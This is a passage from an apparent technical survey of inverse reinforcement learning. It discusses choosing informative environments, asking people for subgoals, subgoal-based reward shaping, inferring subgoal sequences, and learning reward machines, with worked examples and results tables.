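In practice, a learner usually has a list of possible environments and sees sampled trajectories, not whole policies. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) ask for demonstrations where the current estimate is likely to do worst. Their learner samples rewards from the Bayesian posterior. For each environment, it finds the policy that does best on average over these samples, then calculates how much worse that policy does than the best policy for each sampled reward.

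Suppose the learner considers R and R′ equally probable. In the old corridor, walking to the goal is best under both, so the expected loss is zero. In the corridor with the door, walking is worth 0.9 and the door is worth 0.75 on average, so the learner would walk. It would lose 0.1 if R is true and nothing if R′ is true, so the expected loss is 0.05. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration in the corridor with the door.

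In one test, a simulated expert had to reach any of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. The learner could move the obstacles and saw two of the expert's trajectories in each maze. After seeing the expert in three mazes it had chosen, the learner had located all three goals and the strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. The learner also did not find all the goals when the three mazes were random.

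The results were less clear for a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Each method received 50 demonstrations. The table shows each method's average score in environments that supplied no demonstrations, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | IRL, chosen environments | IRL, random environments | IRL, one environment | Cloning, one environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
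| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| One-legged hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| Two-legged runner | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Varying the environment helped for the hopper and the runner, but choosing it carefully was no better than choosing at random. Careful choice clearly helped in the maze and for the swimmer. Cloning did best for the swimmer, where changes to the body and gravity hardly affected the copied policy.

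### Looking for the most informative environment

Villin and colleagues choose environments by how much information they provide about the reward weights, and they prove how quickly the loss falls. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Ask for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, and keep cycling through the list. This is the warm-up.
2. Estimate one set of weights from all the demonstrations so far. From each environment, use only the directions that it can reveal, so that chance variation does not move the estimate in the others.
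3. Calculate the information that each environment would provide if this estimate were correct. The measure is the curvature, or how sensitive behaviour there is to a change in the weights.
4. Ask for demonstrations in the environment that would add the most relative to the information already collected, and return to step 2.

Suppose earlier trips have provided 40 units of information about how much the commuter values speed, but only 1 unit about tolls. A trip in one city would add 4 units about speed and none about tolls, while a trip in another would add 1 unit about speed and 0.5 about tolls. The first trip would provide more information in total, but it would increase the information about speed by only 10%. The second would increase the information about tolls by 50%, so the learner selects the second city for the next demonstration.

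The warm-up is meant to make step 3 reliable. Curvature depends on the person's true weights, so a learner with a very poor estimate of them could misjudge which environments are informative. After the warm-up, the largest loss in any available environment falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the total number of demonstrations. The proven rate for cycling worsens with the number of environments. If only one environment in a hundred is informative, cycling uses 99 of every 100 demonstrations on the others.

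Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on sets of ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and five actions. When every environment in a set gave the same information about the reward, all the methods performed similarly. When the environments were all about equally different, active choice selected them nearly as evenly as cycling did. Active choice helped most when some environments were much more distinctive than others. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations.

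| Method | Training environments equally different | Some much more distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling only | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

IRL in a single environment did worse than cloning in both columns. A reward transfers better than a copied policy only if the demonstrations determine the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment, and demonstrations from one environment were not enough to determine them.

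Another test used 100 random mazes with 49 states each, where the demonstrator tried to reach one of three goals and wait there. Active choice without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60. The theory requires a warm-up whose length depends on unknown quantities, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget. They suggest that this is too long, and that active choice may do well without a warm-up because it naturally begins with directions that earlier demonstrations have not covered.

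The active learner often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the simulated demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good. Kleine Buening and colleagues, by contrast, write that unsolvable mazes yield no information, and their method avoids them because no policy does much worse there than the best one. The value of blocked mazes may also depend on the simulation. A real person who couldn't reach any goal might well stop and wait, and a learner that assumed noisy rationality would wrongly infer that the person liked that square.

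### What no available environment reveals

If every city on the list has a single bridge that each trip must cross, neither active choice nor more demonstrations can show how much the commuter likes crossing it. This matters if the learner later plans a route in a city with a ferry as well. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment is at most of order

1/n + g × B²

leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. B is the largest size that the weight vector can have, and g measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations reduce only the first term. To reduce the second, someone has to add a different kind of environment to the list, such as a city with two ways across the river. For environments already on the list, g is zero.

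A wrong temperature also causes a loss that more demonstrations can't remove and that grows with the square of the relative error in β. This loss arises because the learner in this theory also acts noisily, so a reward of the wrong scale makes it act with the wrong amount of randomness. A learner that always took the best action would avoid this loss.

### Practical limits

Computer programs gave the demonstrations in all of these experiments. Villin and colleagues' demonstrator followed the assumed model exactly, with a known temperature, in environments small enough for the learner to list every state. People may behave differently in an environment that someone has just rearranged. A person who hasn't noticed the new door will walk past it, and the learner will take this as evidence for R′. Letting people explore each environment before they demonstrate would reduce this problem but would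 take more of their time.

Choosing environments also adds computation. In every round, the continuous-task version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method has to solve a new planning problem for each combination of environment and reward estimate, or roughly 2,000 problems for 20 environments and ten rounds. Villin and colleagues reduce this computation by reusing policies from the IRL step, but their method still has to find an optimal policy for every environment, which takes a lot of computation when there are many environments.

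Choosing environments to save demonstrations is worthwhile only if the environment is easy to change. A robotics laboratory can move an object or change its weight in minutes, and a driving simulator can change the road surface instantly, while every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Closing a bridge to learn a commuter's preferences would be impractical, but a learner could use trips made during roadworks or compare trips at different times of day.

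When environments are hard to change, the person can give several demonstrations in each one before it is altered. In Villin and colleagues' theory, no demonstrations are wasted as long as the number per environment stays within a limit. With deterministic dynamics, that limit is the number of learnable weights times the square of the task's length. They also describe a way to choose all the environments in advance, by calculating how much information each would provide if the person's reward were zero. This method has a looser guarantee, but it lets an expert who is available for only one afternoon work through a prepared list.

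## Asking the human for subgoals

When nobody can change the environment, a learner can still ask the person for *subgoals* instead of another full demonstration. A subgoal is an intermediate state on the way to the task's final goal, and people can often name one. A driver teaching a car to park might name the spot where the car has to stop and turn before it enters the space. Subgoals divide the task into parts, so the person can give a *partial demonstration*, which covers only the part from one subgoal to the next.

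### Human-Interactive IRL, step by step

Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method around this idea. It extends maximum entropy IRL, with a neural network computing the reward from an image of the state. The learner knows the dynamics. The method has four steps:

1. *Demonstrate and divide.* The person gives one or two full demonstrations and names the subgoals. The learner fits a first reward to the demonstrations.
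2. *Try each part.* From a random starting state, the learner tries to reach the first subgoal, then the next, and so on to the final goal.
3. *Demonstrate the failed parts.* If the learner struggles with a part, the person demonstrates only that part.
4. *Refit the reward.* The learner fits the reward again, using all the demonstrations and its own failed attempts, and returns to step 2.

A state is a subgoal if nearly every successful route passes through it. Pan and colleagues give the example of a doorway between two rooms. Routes with different starting points and destinations all pass through it. The definition also allows for two doorways, where each route needs only one of them.

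The learner counts as struggling with a part of the task if it takes more steps than the minimum plus an allowance. In the conference version, Pan and Shen (2018) set the allowance at 20 steps for difficult tasks and 5 for easy ones.

This rule works well only if the person wants the shortest route. Suppose the person prefers a 28-step route that avoids a school. A learner that correctly inferred this preference would fail, and the method would treat its route as an example of what not to do, while a learner that cut across a flower bed and took 22 steps would pass.

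To learn from failures, Pan and colleagues adapt a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues, which keeps two sets of weights and adds their rewards together. One set moves towards the demonstrator's feature averages, as in ordinary maximum entropy IRL. The other set is

θ_f = (learner's average features − average features of the failures) / λ

A feature that is more common in the failed attempts than in the learner's current behaviour therefore gets a negative weight. For example, if the failed attempts touch the kerb three times on average, the current policy touches it once, and λ is 10, then the weight on touching the kerb is (1 − 3)/10 = −0.2. The program gradually reduces λ, so failures count for more as training continues.

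The method saves demonstration effort only when the difficulty is concentrated in some parts of the task. Suppose a task takes 60 steps, and two subgoals divide it into three equal parts. If the learner needs four more demonstrations of only the middle part after one full demonstration, the person demonstrates 60 + 4 × 20 = 140 steps in total. Repeating the whole task each time would take 60 + 4 × 60 = 300 steps. If the learner needed four more demonstrations of every part, partial demonstrations would also add up to 300 steps.

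### The experiments

Pan and colleagues tested the method in grids of 12 × 12, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 squares, and in a car-parking simulation with about 5,000 states. They compared it with three alternatives:

- ordinary maximum entropy IRL, trained on a fixed set of full demonstrations
- an interactive version without subgoals, in which the learner receives another full demonstration whenever it struggles
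- an interactive version with randomly placed subgoals.

For each method, they measured how many steps the learner took to finish the test tasks after a given number of demonstrated steps. Human-Interactive IRL generally needed the fewest demonstrated steps to learn short routes, and in the parking task it came close to the best possible performance. In the 32 × 32 grid, it began slightly behind the version with full demonstrations but reached a similar level with fewer demonstrated steps.

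Random subgoals worked in the 12 × 12 grid but failed in the 16 × 16 grid. Pan and colleagues explain that a random square in a small grid has a fair chance of being near a critical one. The random version also divided the task and used partial demonstrations, so its failure in the larger grid suggests that the position of the subgoals matters.

The comparison with ordinary IRL is less informative. All four methods trained for the same number of iterations, and Pan and colleagues suggest that ordinary IRL did worst because it had more data to fit and may have needed more iterations. If so, its poor result doesn't show how many demonstrations it needs.

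A person chose the subgoals, but a shortest-path program produced the demonstrations. Human demonstrations could be worse or better than the program's. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied a learner that decides when it has seen enough demonstrations. On average, 14% of users' demonstrations in a grid task and 8% in a driving task were suboptimal. Even so, the learner needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from users than it did in simulation, where a program chose them at random. The researchers suspect that people picked more informative examples.

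Pan and colleagues also did not count the effort of naming subgoals. In the invented task, partial demonstrations save 160 steps, so the saving would disappear if naming each of the two subgoals took as much effort as demonstrating 80 steps.

Finally, they measured how quickly the learner finished, not how accurate its reward was. In the grids, the test tasks used the same map and destination as training. Many wrong rewards can pass such a test, as R′ would in the old corridor.

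### Three effects of a subgoal

A subgoal can rule out some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. It can also make planning easier by splitting a long problem into short ones, and direct the person's demonstrations to the parts that are hard for the learner. Pan and colleagues' experiments combine these effects, but other work helps to separate them.

#### Ruling out rewards

A subgoal rules out a reward only if it gives the learner information that conflicts with that reward. Pan and colleagues formally define subgoals as the states that every route from start to goal passes through. A learner that knows the dynamics can find these states on its own, by deleting each state in turn and checking whether the goal is still reachable. So when a human names one of them, this doesn't rule out any rewards, just as a commuter's trips across a city's only bridge don't reveal whether they like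 crossing it.

A subgoal is more informative when the person could have reached the goal without it. Suppose two routes to work are equally fast, and the commuter says stopping at the bakery on one of them is part of the trip. The learner can then rule out every reward function under which the route without the bakery is just as good.

In *Learning from Sparse Demonstrations* (2020), a person supplies a few *keyframes* instead of full demonstrations. Keyframes are positions the robot should pass through at given times. The program looks for a cost function, or negative reward, whose best trajectory comes close to the keyframes. It also adjusts the timing, since the person may ask for a pace that does not suit the robot. With keyframes placed around two gates, a drone learned to fly through both and reach its goal. But the method found a cost function whose best trajectory came close to the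 keyframes wherever the researchers put them, so a close fit is weak evidence that the cost function matches what the person wants.

Subgoals can also prevent a learner from inferring that the person wants nothing. Suppose someone walks from the hall to the kitchen to fetch a key, returns to the hall, and then enters the study. If the state records only which room the person is in, and the person could have stayed put at any time, then all three moves are optimal only if every room has the same reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) points out that fitting one reward to a series of subgoals is likely to return zero everywhere, and instead estimates a separate reward for each part. Alternatively, the state could also record whether the person has the key.

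#### Shortening the problem

With two possible actions at each step, a 60-step task has 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible action sequences. If the task is split into three separate 20-step parts, there are about 3 million in total. A planner can avoid searching through these sequences by storing a value for every state, but a robot arm usually has too many states to list.

*PILOT* (2026) measured how much subgoals help planning when no reward is learned. Its planner controls a robot arm using a model that predicts the results of actions. The subgoals are images from a generated video of the task, and a learned policy suggests which actions to try. The researchers tested each method on ten long tasks, with five starting states per task.

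| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Planning without subgoals, with or without the policy's suggestions | 0% |
| Planning with generated subgoals | 22% |
| Following the learned policy without planning | 38% |
| Planning with generated subgoals and the policy's suggestions | 60% |
| Planning with expert subgoals and the policy's suggestions | 88% |

The expert subgoals came from a recording of an expert doing the same task, so getting them still requires a demonstration. They improved planning but provided no evidence about which reward was correct.

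#### Directing demonstrations to the hard parts

Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much human effort partial demonstrations require. Their robot arm had to reach a cube without hitting an obstacle, and the researchers had already specified the reward. When a change in the workspace made the robot fail in simulation, an operator guided a virtual copy of the arm. One operator recorded ten complete demonstrations and ten partial ones.

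| | Complete | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed for ten usable demonstrations | 230 | 77 |
| Time | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Workload score out of 100 | 60.8 | 46.7 |

The partial demonstrations were easier partly because they stopped 5 to 10 centimetres from the cube, leaving out the precise final approach. Human-Interactive IRL would instead have people demonstrate the hard part, so counting steps can underestimate the work. If each step of the middle part in the invented task took three times as much effort as any other step, a full demonstration would take 100 units of effort and a partial one 60. The total would be 340 units with partial demonstrations and 500 with full ones, reducing the saving from 53% to 32%.

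Sun and colleagues' robot succeeded in 83% to 100% of test episodes after training with the partial demonstrations. The demonstrations did not improve final success here, since a robot that retrained without them reached 100%. Two methods that trained the robot to copy the operator's actions more directly reached 0% and 17%. An IRL program could make a similar mistake if it treated a partial demonstration as a complete one, because the person would appear to want to stop at the subgoal. The program needs to be told that the recording stopped because that part of the task was over.

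People may need to know what the learner has misunderstood, as well as where it fails. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. All participants knew the four objectives, such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. When the robot named the objective it was uncertain about, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. When participants instead watched the robot carry out its current plan, the new demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.016, about the same as with no guidance. Watching a failed attempt in Human-Interactive IRL might also not show the person what to demonstrate differently.

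*Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can divide a task usefully. Sixteen people taught a real robot to move a carton from a box to a shelf. The robot had to put the carton down on the way and grasp it again from the side. Each participant taught the task both in a single movement and in segments they chose. With each method, they could start over and repeat the teaching up to three times. The robot copied the movements and did not infer a reward.

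Ten participants did better with segments, five did better with a single movement, and one did equally well with both. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time. The average scores did not differ significantly either. Dividing the task did not significantly increase mental demand, although three people found it hard to decide where to divide it. Participants felt less rushed with segments but found them more physically demanding.

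The segments also helped people limit their corrections. In the single-movement version, participants could correct just the faulty part, but five reported continuing to the end of the task. With segments, the robot could perform the parts it had already learned, and the participant could take over from there. One participant compared this to being able to "save my work".

### Do subgoal states deserve a higher reward?

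Pan and colleagues argue that subgoal states should have higher rewards than the states around them. They compare two trips that are identical except that one ends in a subgoal and the other in an ordinary state. Intuitively, they write, the trip to the subgoal is more probable. In the maximum entropy model, a more probable trip has a higher total reward, so the subgoal must have a higher reward than the ordinary state.

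This reasoning applies only to complete trips, and a person crossing a building doesn't normally end the trip in a doorway. People can visit a state often without valuing it, because the probability of an unfinished trip also depends on what they can do next. In the corridor under R, moving from s₀ to s₁ and moving to the dead end both give a reward of 0, but a noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses s₁ about 77% of the time because the goal lies beyond it.

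Pan and colleagues also argue that states which appear more often in the demonstrations typically receive higher rewards, so extra demonstrations around the subgoals will help the learner. But the teaching procedure changes how often states appear. In the invented task, the middle part is a third of the task but makes up 100 of the 140 demonstrated steps (71%). A program that assumed the person normally divides their time this way would infer that they like to linger there.

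Human-Interactive IRL partly corrects for this by starting its simulated trips from the states where the demonstrations began. For a fair comparison, the simulated trips would also have to end where the demonstrations ended. Alternatively, a program could fit the probability of each recorded action given the state where the person took it. Extra recordings from one part would then provide more information about the choices there without making that part look attractive, as long as the demonstrator model is correct.

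An inflated reward for a subgoal is hard to detect in the original environment. If every route crosses the subgoal exactly once, the extra reward adds nearly the same amount to each. The error affects the learner's choice of route only when a new route avoids the subgoal.

### Subgoal as bonus or as shaping

The corridor with the extra door has such a route. Suppose the true reward R counts only the goal. The person names s₁ as a subgoal, and the programmer adds a bonus of 0.5 for reaching it. Walking is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, while the door is still worth 1. The learner walks instead of using the door and loses 0.1 of true reward. Any bonus above 0.1 has the same effect.

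If the learner could also step back from s₁ to s₀, the bonus would do more harm. The learner could collect 0.5 on every second step by moving back and forth between the two states, which would be worth about 2.63 in total, so it would never go to the goal.

The programmer could instead encode the subgoal as potential-based shaping, with Φ(s₁) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 in every other state. This gives the same rewards as R′ on the steps of the old corridor, so walking is still worth 0.9.

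A learner that had inferred R′ from demonstrations ignored the door, because it had no information that R′ contained a potential. Here the programmer added the potential, so they can also apply the formula to the new step. Both states that the door connects have a potential of 0, so the door is still worth 1 and the learner takes it.

Shaping protects the learner from a misleading bonus, but it provides no new information about the reward, because every reward that fitted an optimal person's demonstrations before shaping still fits them. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a potential is equivalent to a starting estimate of each action's long-run value. A good estimate can speed up learning, and the learner can correct a bad one through experience. Many practical systems use potentials that change during training, or other progress signals,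 and lose the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

#### Shaping with subgoals from real people

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, collected subgoals from people and used them to train programs whose rewards were already known. Ten people each marked two subgoals on the maps of two navigation tasks: moving through a grid of four connected rooms and rolling a ball past obstacles. Another five people wrote how a robot arm should pick up and move an object.

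The simplest potential is a positive number η at the subgoal and zero everywhere else. With η = 1 and γ = 0.99, the learner gets a shaping reward of 0.99 for entering the subgoal and −1 for leaving it. If the subgoal is a doorway, this is equivalent to initially estimating that the doorway is worth more than the room beyond it, which probably encourages the learner to keep returning to the doorway. Okudo and Yamada instead multiply η by the number of subgoals reached so far. The learner then gets 0.99 for reaching the first subgoal, only −0.01 for each step after that, and 0.98 for reaching the second subgoal.

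The table shows how long each method took to reach a set level of performance. Lower numbers are better.

| Task and measure | No subgoals | Human subgoals, counted | Random subgoals, counted | Human subgoals, simplest potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: attempts until the route took at most 50 steps | 54 | 36 | 38 | 376 |
| Rolling ball: attempts until the route took at most 1,000 steps | 101 | 64 | 72 | 92 |
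| Robot arm: training rounds until 60% success | 110 | 75 | 175 | 189 |

Human subgoals had the best average in all three rows, but they were statistically significantly better than no subgoals only in the ball task. With the robot arm, they were significantly better than random subgoals and the simplest potential. Random subgoals did nearly as well as human ones in the two navigation tasks, perhaps because many random states were on a good route. Okudo and Yamada estimate that about 65% of the random states in the four rooms were on an optimal route, compared with about 20% in the ball task and none in the robot task.

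Learning also depends on the value of η. The best values in the navigation tasks were one-hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal, and a value of 1 in the four rooms could make learning worse. Tuning η is therefore necessary and takes additional training runs.

A potential that counts subgoals also has to return to zero when the task ends. Okudo and Yamada's proof that the best policy stays the same sums rewards over an endless trip, where discounting removes the final potential. In the corridor, with η = 0.5, if the count stayed at 1 when the learner reached the goal through s₁, walking would be worth about 1.31. The leftover potential would act as a bonus, and the learner would ignore the door again.

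People chose sensible subgoals with little instruction. Half the participants in the four-room task put one in a hallway. All five who wrote about the robot arm named the same two subgoals: moving the arm to where it could grasp the object, and grasping it. Okudo and Yamada asked them to teach the robot as they would teach a child, because some people in a preliminary experiment had not known how to teach it. The researchers assumed naming subgoals is easier than giving demonstrations, but did not test this.

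Recent work uses AI models to reduce the effort further. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a language model writes the subgoals and scores progress towards them, and the program uses the scores as a potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the person provides only a short description of the goal. Both approaches can speed up learning when the reward is known, but the learner can't infer from a potential whether the person values a place along the way.

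### What to ask about a subgoal

How the learner should use a subgoal depends on why the person named it. The table shows how much true reward the learner loses in the corridor with the door.

| What reaching s₁ is worth to the person | Subgoal entered as a bonus of 0.5 | Subgoal entered as shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since it is only on the way | 0.1, because the learner ignores the door | 0 |
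| 0.5 for its own sake | 0 | 0.4, because the learner takes the door |

So when someone names a subgoal, the learner should ask whether they want to reach it for its own sake or only pass through it on the way. The learner can ask this more concretely as whether they would take a new route that avoided the subgoal. In the corridor example, the person can say whether they would use the door without anyone having to build it. Reaching s₁ is worth at most 0.1 to an optimal person who would take the door, and at least 0.1 to one who would still walk.

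The person can also be asked how far they would go to keep the subgoal. A commuter who would drive five extra minutes to pass the bakery, but not ten, values that subgoal at between five and ten minutes of driving. The learner can then set the size of the bonus from this answer instead of a number the programmer picked.

Some subgoals are required but not rewarding in themselves. For example, a courier has to collect a parcel from the depot before delivering it. A bonus for visiting the depot could encourage repeated visits, and shaping alone would let the learner go straight to the customer without the parcel. The state should record whether the parcel is in the van, and the learner should be rewarded for reaching the customer only if it is. Shaping can then help the learner find the depot without changing what counts as a delivery.

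People can misjudge what they would do on a route they have never seen, so the learner should allow for wrong answers. If people answer such questions correctly nine times out of ten, whichever way they would choose, one answer changes the odds between R and R′ by a factor of 9. With a noisy demonstrator at β = 1, the learner would need about seventy demonstrations in the corridor with the door to learn as much.

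## Finding subgoals in the demonstrations and learning their order

Human-Interactive IRL needs a person to name the subgoals. A learner can also look for them in the demonstrations by working out when the person switched from one subgoal to another. It then needs a way to describe tasks in which the order of the steps matters, and a reward that depends only on the state can't describe them.

### Why a reward on states cannot express an order

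Suppose a person starts in the middle square of a three-square corridor, with a key in the left square and a locked door in the right square. The person goes left to take the key, then comes back and goes right to open the door. The person therefore goes left from the middle square the first time and right the second time.

Now suppose the learner records only the person's square and assigns a reward to each square. As in the earlier example of the key in the kitchen, both choices can be optimal only if the left and right squares are worth the same, which gives the person no reason to prefer either direction. Modeling the person's choices as noisy doesn't help either. If the person goes left from the middle with probability p, the two recorded choices together have probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4 no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees.

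The problem goes away if the state also records whether the person has the key, because the middle square then counts as two states, each with its own best action. But the programmer has to know in advance that the key matters.

### Inferring a changing series of subgoals

Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, assume that the person is always heading for some subgoal, which may change during a demonstration. Each subgoal is a reward function that is positive in one state and zero everywhere else. The learner has to infer where the subgoals are and which steps belong to each.

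They build on a 2012 method by Michini and How that does not fix the number of subgoals in advance. Its prior assigns a step to an existing subgoal with probability proportional to the number of steps that subgoal already has, and to a new subgoal with probability proportional to a constant α. If one subgoal has 8 steps, another has 4, and α is 1, these probabilities are 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. The learner can always add a subgoal, but the new one has to explain the steps well enough to make up for its low prior probability.

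This prior ignores where and when a step happened, so a single stumble can look like a change of purpose. Šošić and colleagues instead link items that are close together, and all the items that a chain of links connects share a subgoal. Their method has two versions:

- The *spatial* version links states, and measures distance by how many steps the best route between them takes on average. Each state has only one subgoal.
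- The *temporal* version links recorded steps, and measures distance by the time between them. The same state can have different subgoals at different times.

If the state doesn't include the key, only the temporal version can explain the trip to the door. However, it ties each subgoal to a time in the recording rather than to an event such as taking the key.

Both versions sample many possible divisions of the data and average their predictions. Before sampling, the program has to solve a planning problem for every state that could be a subgoal. Considering only the states the person visited reduces this work, but it excludes any subgoal the person was heading for but never reached.

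#### Places that look like subgoals

Šošić and colleagues found that the usual noisy model favours some places as subgoals for reasons unrelated to the person's intentions. Suppose an agent has to move at every step, a subgoal gives 1 point for each step that ends there, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the subgoal is in the middle of a room, the agent has to step away and come back, so it collects a point on every second step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3. In a corner, it can keep walking into the wall and collect a point on every step, for a total of 10. The difference between good and bad actions is therefore larger for the corner, so the model gives mistakes a lower probability when someone is heading there. Steps that lead towards both places then count as evidence for the corner. A milder form of this bias affects places that people must pass through to get from one area to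 another.

To reduce the bias, they rescale the Q-values in each state so that the worst action has a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it then has no effect on the inferred subgoals. But rescaling can't add information that the demonstrations lack. In one test, every square in three corridors ahead of the agent explained its steps equally well, so the learner could not tell which was the subgoal.

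#### Experiments

The first large test used random environments with 100 states and 10 actions. A simulated expert chose the best action 90% of the time, and each recording lasted ten steps. When few states had a reward, the spatial version needed much less data than maximum-margin or maximum entropy IRL to learn a good policy. It also did better than these methods when every state had its own random reward, even though a few subgoals can't summarise such a reward.

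The researchers then guided a real robot arm through eight tasks by hand. In one task, the arm visited several marked positions and returned to the start. A single reward on states fails here because, if one position were worth more than the others, the arm would get more reward by staying near it than by repeating the cycle. The spatial version learned the cycle from four recordings.

To test the temporal version, the researchers divided all eight recordings into segments by hand and treated the end of each segment as a true subgoal. The average error of the inferred subgoals was more than 70% smaller than with Michini and How's method, and in most tasks the typical error was about 1 centimetre, the width of a grid square. Because the researchers marked the segments themselves, the test measures agreement with an observer's interpretation of the movement.

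### Dividing the recording first

Some methods divide the demonstration before they infer any rewards. Šošić and colleagues describe one of these, hierarchical IRL, which Krishnan and colleagues introduced in 2016. It looks for regions where a linear description of the motion stops fitting, and treats them as transitions between stages of the task. The method then adds the last subgoal reached to the state, which solves the problem of the key and the door. However, each step passes only its best estimate to the next, so later steps can't correct a bad division. A bend in the corridor might also change the motion enough to look like a new stage.

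The subgoal variant in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* relies on another program, such as one that detects sudden changes in a series of measurements, to divide the demonstration into parts. It then applies Ng and Russell's optimality condition separately to each part, using only the states that the person visited in that part. If the dynamics are deterministic, the method treats a move to any unvisited state as standing still. It therefore never compares the person's route with the routes they rejected, which could have shown why they chose it. In the paper's example, a simulated snake on a 48 × 48 grid chases a reward that moves to a random square whenever the snake collects it. The researchers told the program when the reward moved.

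### Learning subgoals from task descriptions

A person can also describe the steps without marking them in the recording. *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) pairs each demonstration with a description such as "collect-wood then craft-boat". The program is given the meanings of "then", "or" and "and", but not of subgoals such as "collect-wood". For each subgoal, it trains a neural network to recognise the states in which that subgoal has been achieved.

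Training repeats three steps. The program first searches for the most efficient way to finish the task from each recorded state, using its current guess about what the terms in the task description mean. It then scores the person's actions by how closely they match this plan, choosing the times to switch between subgoals that give the highest total score. Finally, it adjusts the networks to raise that score. For example, if the description were "take-key then open-door" and the person moved left, those moves would make sense only if the person could take the key there.

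The table shows the percentage of tasks that each method completed in Crafting World, a simplified version of Minecraft, and in a continuous maze called Playroom. The new tasks combined familiar subgoals in ways that did not occur in training.

| Method | Crafting World, familiar tasks | Crafting World, new tasks | Playroom, familiar tasks | Playroom, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Subgoals | 99.6 | 97.8 | 82.0 | 78.2 |
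| Maximum entropy IRL | 36.5 | 1.8 | 28.3 | 9.6 |
| Cloning | 11.2 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 4.8 |
| Cloning with structured descriptions | 5.2 | 0.3 | 38.2 | 31.5 |

Some of this advantage may not come from the subgoals. Rational Subgoals received the descriptions in a structured form and had a model of the environment, while each competing method lacked at least one of these. Luo and colleagues used 400 demonstrations per task, or 20,800 for the 52 training tasks in Crafting World, although they write that the method needs only a small number.

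The program also learns the order of the subgoals by counting how often each one came before another in the demonstrations. When someone asks only for a boat, it can try collecting wood first. On tasks with four or five subgoals, a search that used this order reached a 70% success rate after examining 4,311 possibilities, compared with 19,220 for a search without subgoals. Using the subgoals without their order was worse than not using them, probably because the program wasted time on unreasonable sequences. These savings are in planning, since all the searches came after the demonstrations.

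### Reward machines

A *reward machine* represents an order of subgoals as part of the reward. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as a type of finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of conditions. Researchers call these conditions *nodes* to avoid confusion with the states of the environment. At each step, the machine reads a label for the person's current state, such as "key", "door" or "neither". The label and the current node together determine the next node and the reward.

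The task with the key and the door needs a machine with three nodes, which starts in "no key".

| Current node | Label | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | key | has key | 0 |
| No key | door or neither | no key | 0 |
| Has key | door | door open | 1 |
| Has key | key or neither | has key | 0 |
| Door open | any | door open | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, a person in the middle square without the key can get 0.81 by going left first and 0.66 by going right first. With the key, going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0.81. The best action in the middle square therefore depends on whether the person has the key.

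Programmers first wrote reward machines by hand to specify tasks. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* showed that a program can learn one from experience. The problem is harder for an IRL program, which is given neither the rewards nor the nodes.

### Learning a reward machine from a person's policy

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, assume that the learner knows the environment and the label of every state. In the basic version, it also knows the probability of each action in each state after each possible history of labels. They also assume that the person is noisily rational and that the learner is given an upper limit on the number of nodes.

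If the person acts differently in the same state after two histories, the machine must be in different nodes after those histories. In the corridor, the person first goes left from the middle, but after visiting the key they go right from there, so a machine with one node can't be correct. The learner collects all such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine that separates the two histories in every pair. It then uses ordinary IRL to calculate the rewards.

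The learner only needs histories of up to |S|u² steps, where |S| is the number of states and u is the maximum number of nodes. For the corridor, that is 27 steps. Any longer history must repeat a combination of state, true node and node in the learned machine. Removing the steps between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination, so the longer one adds no information.

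#### What the guarantee leaves open

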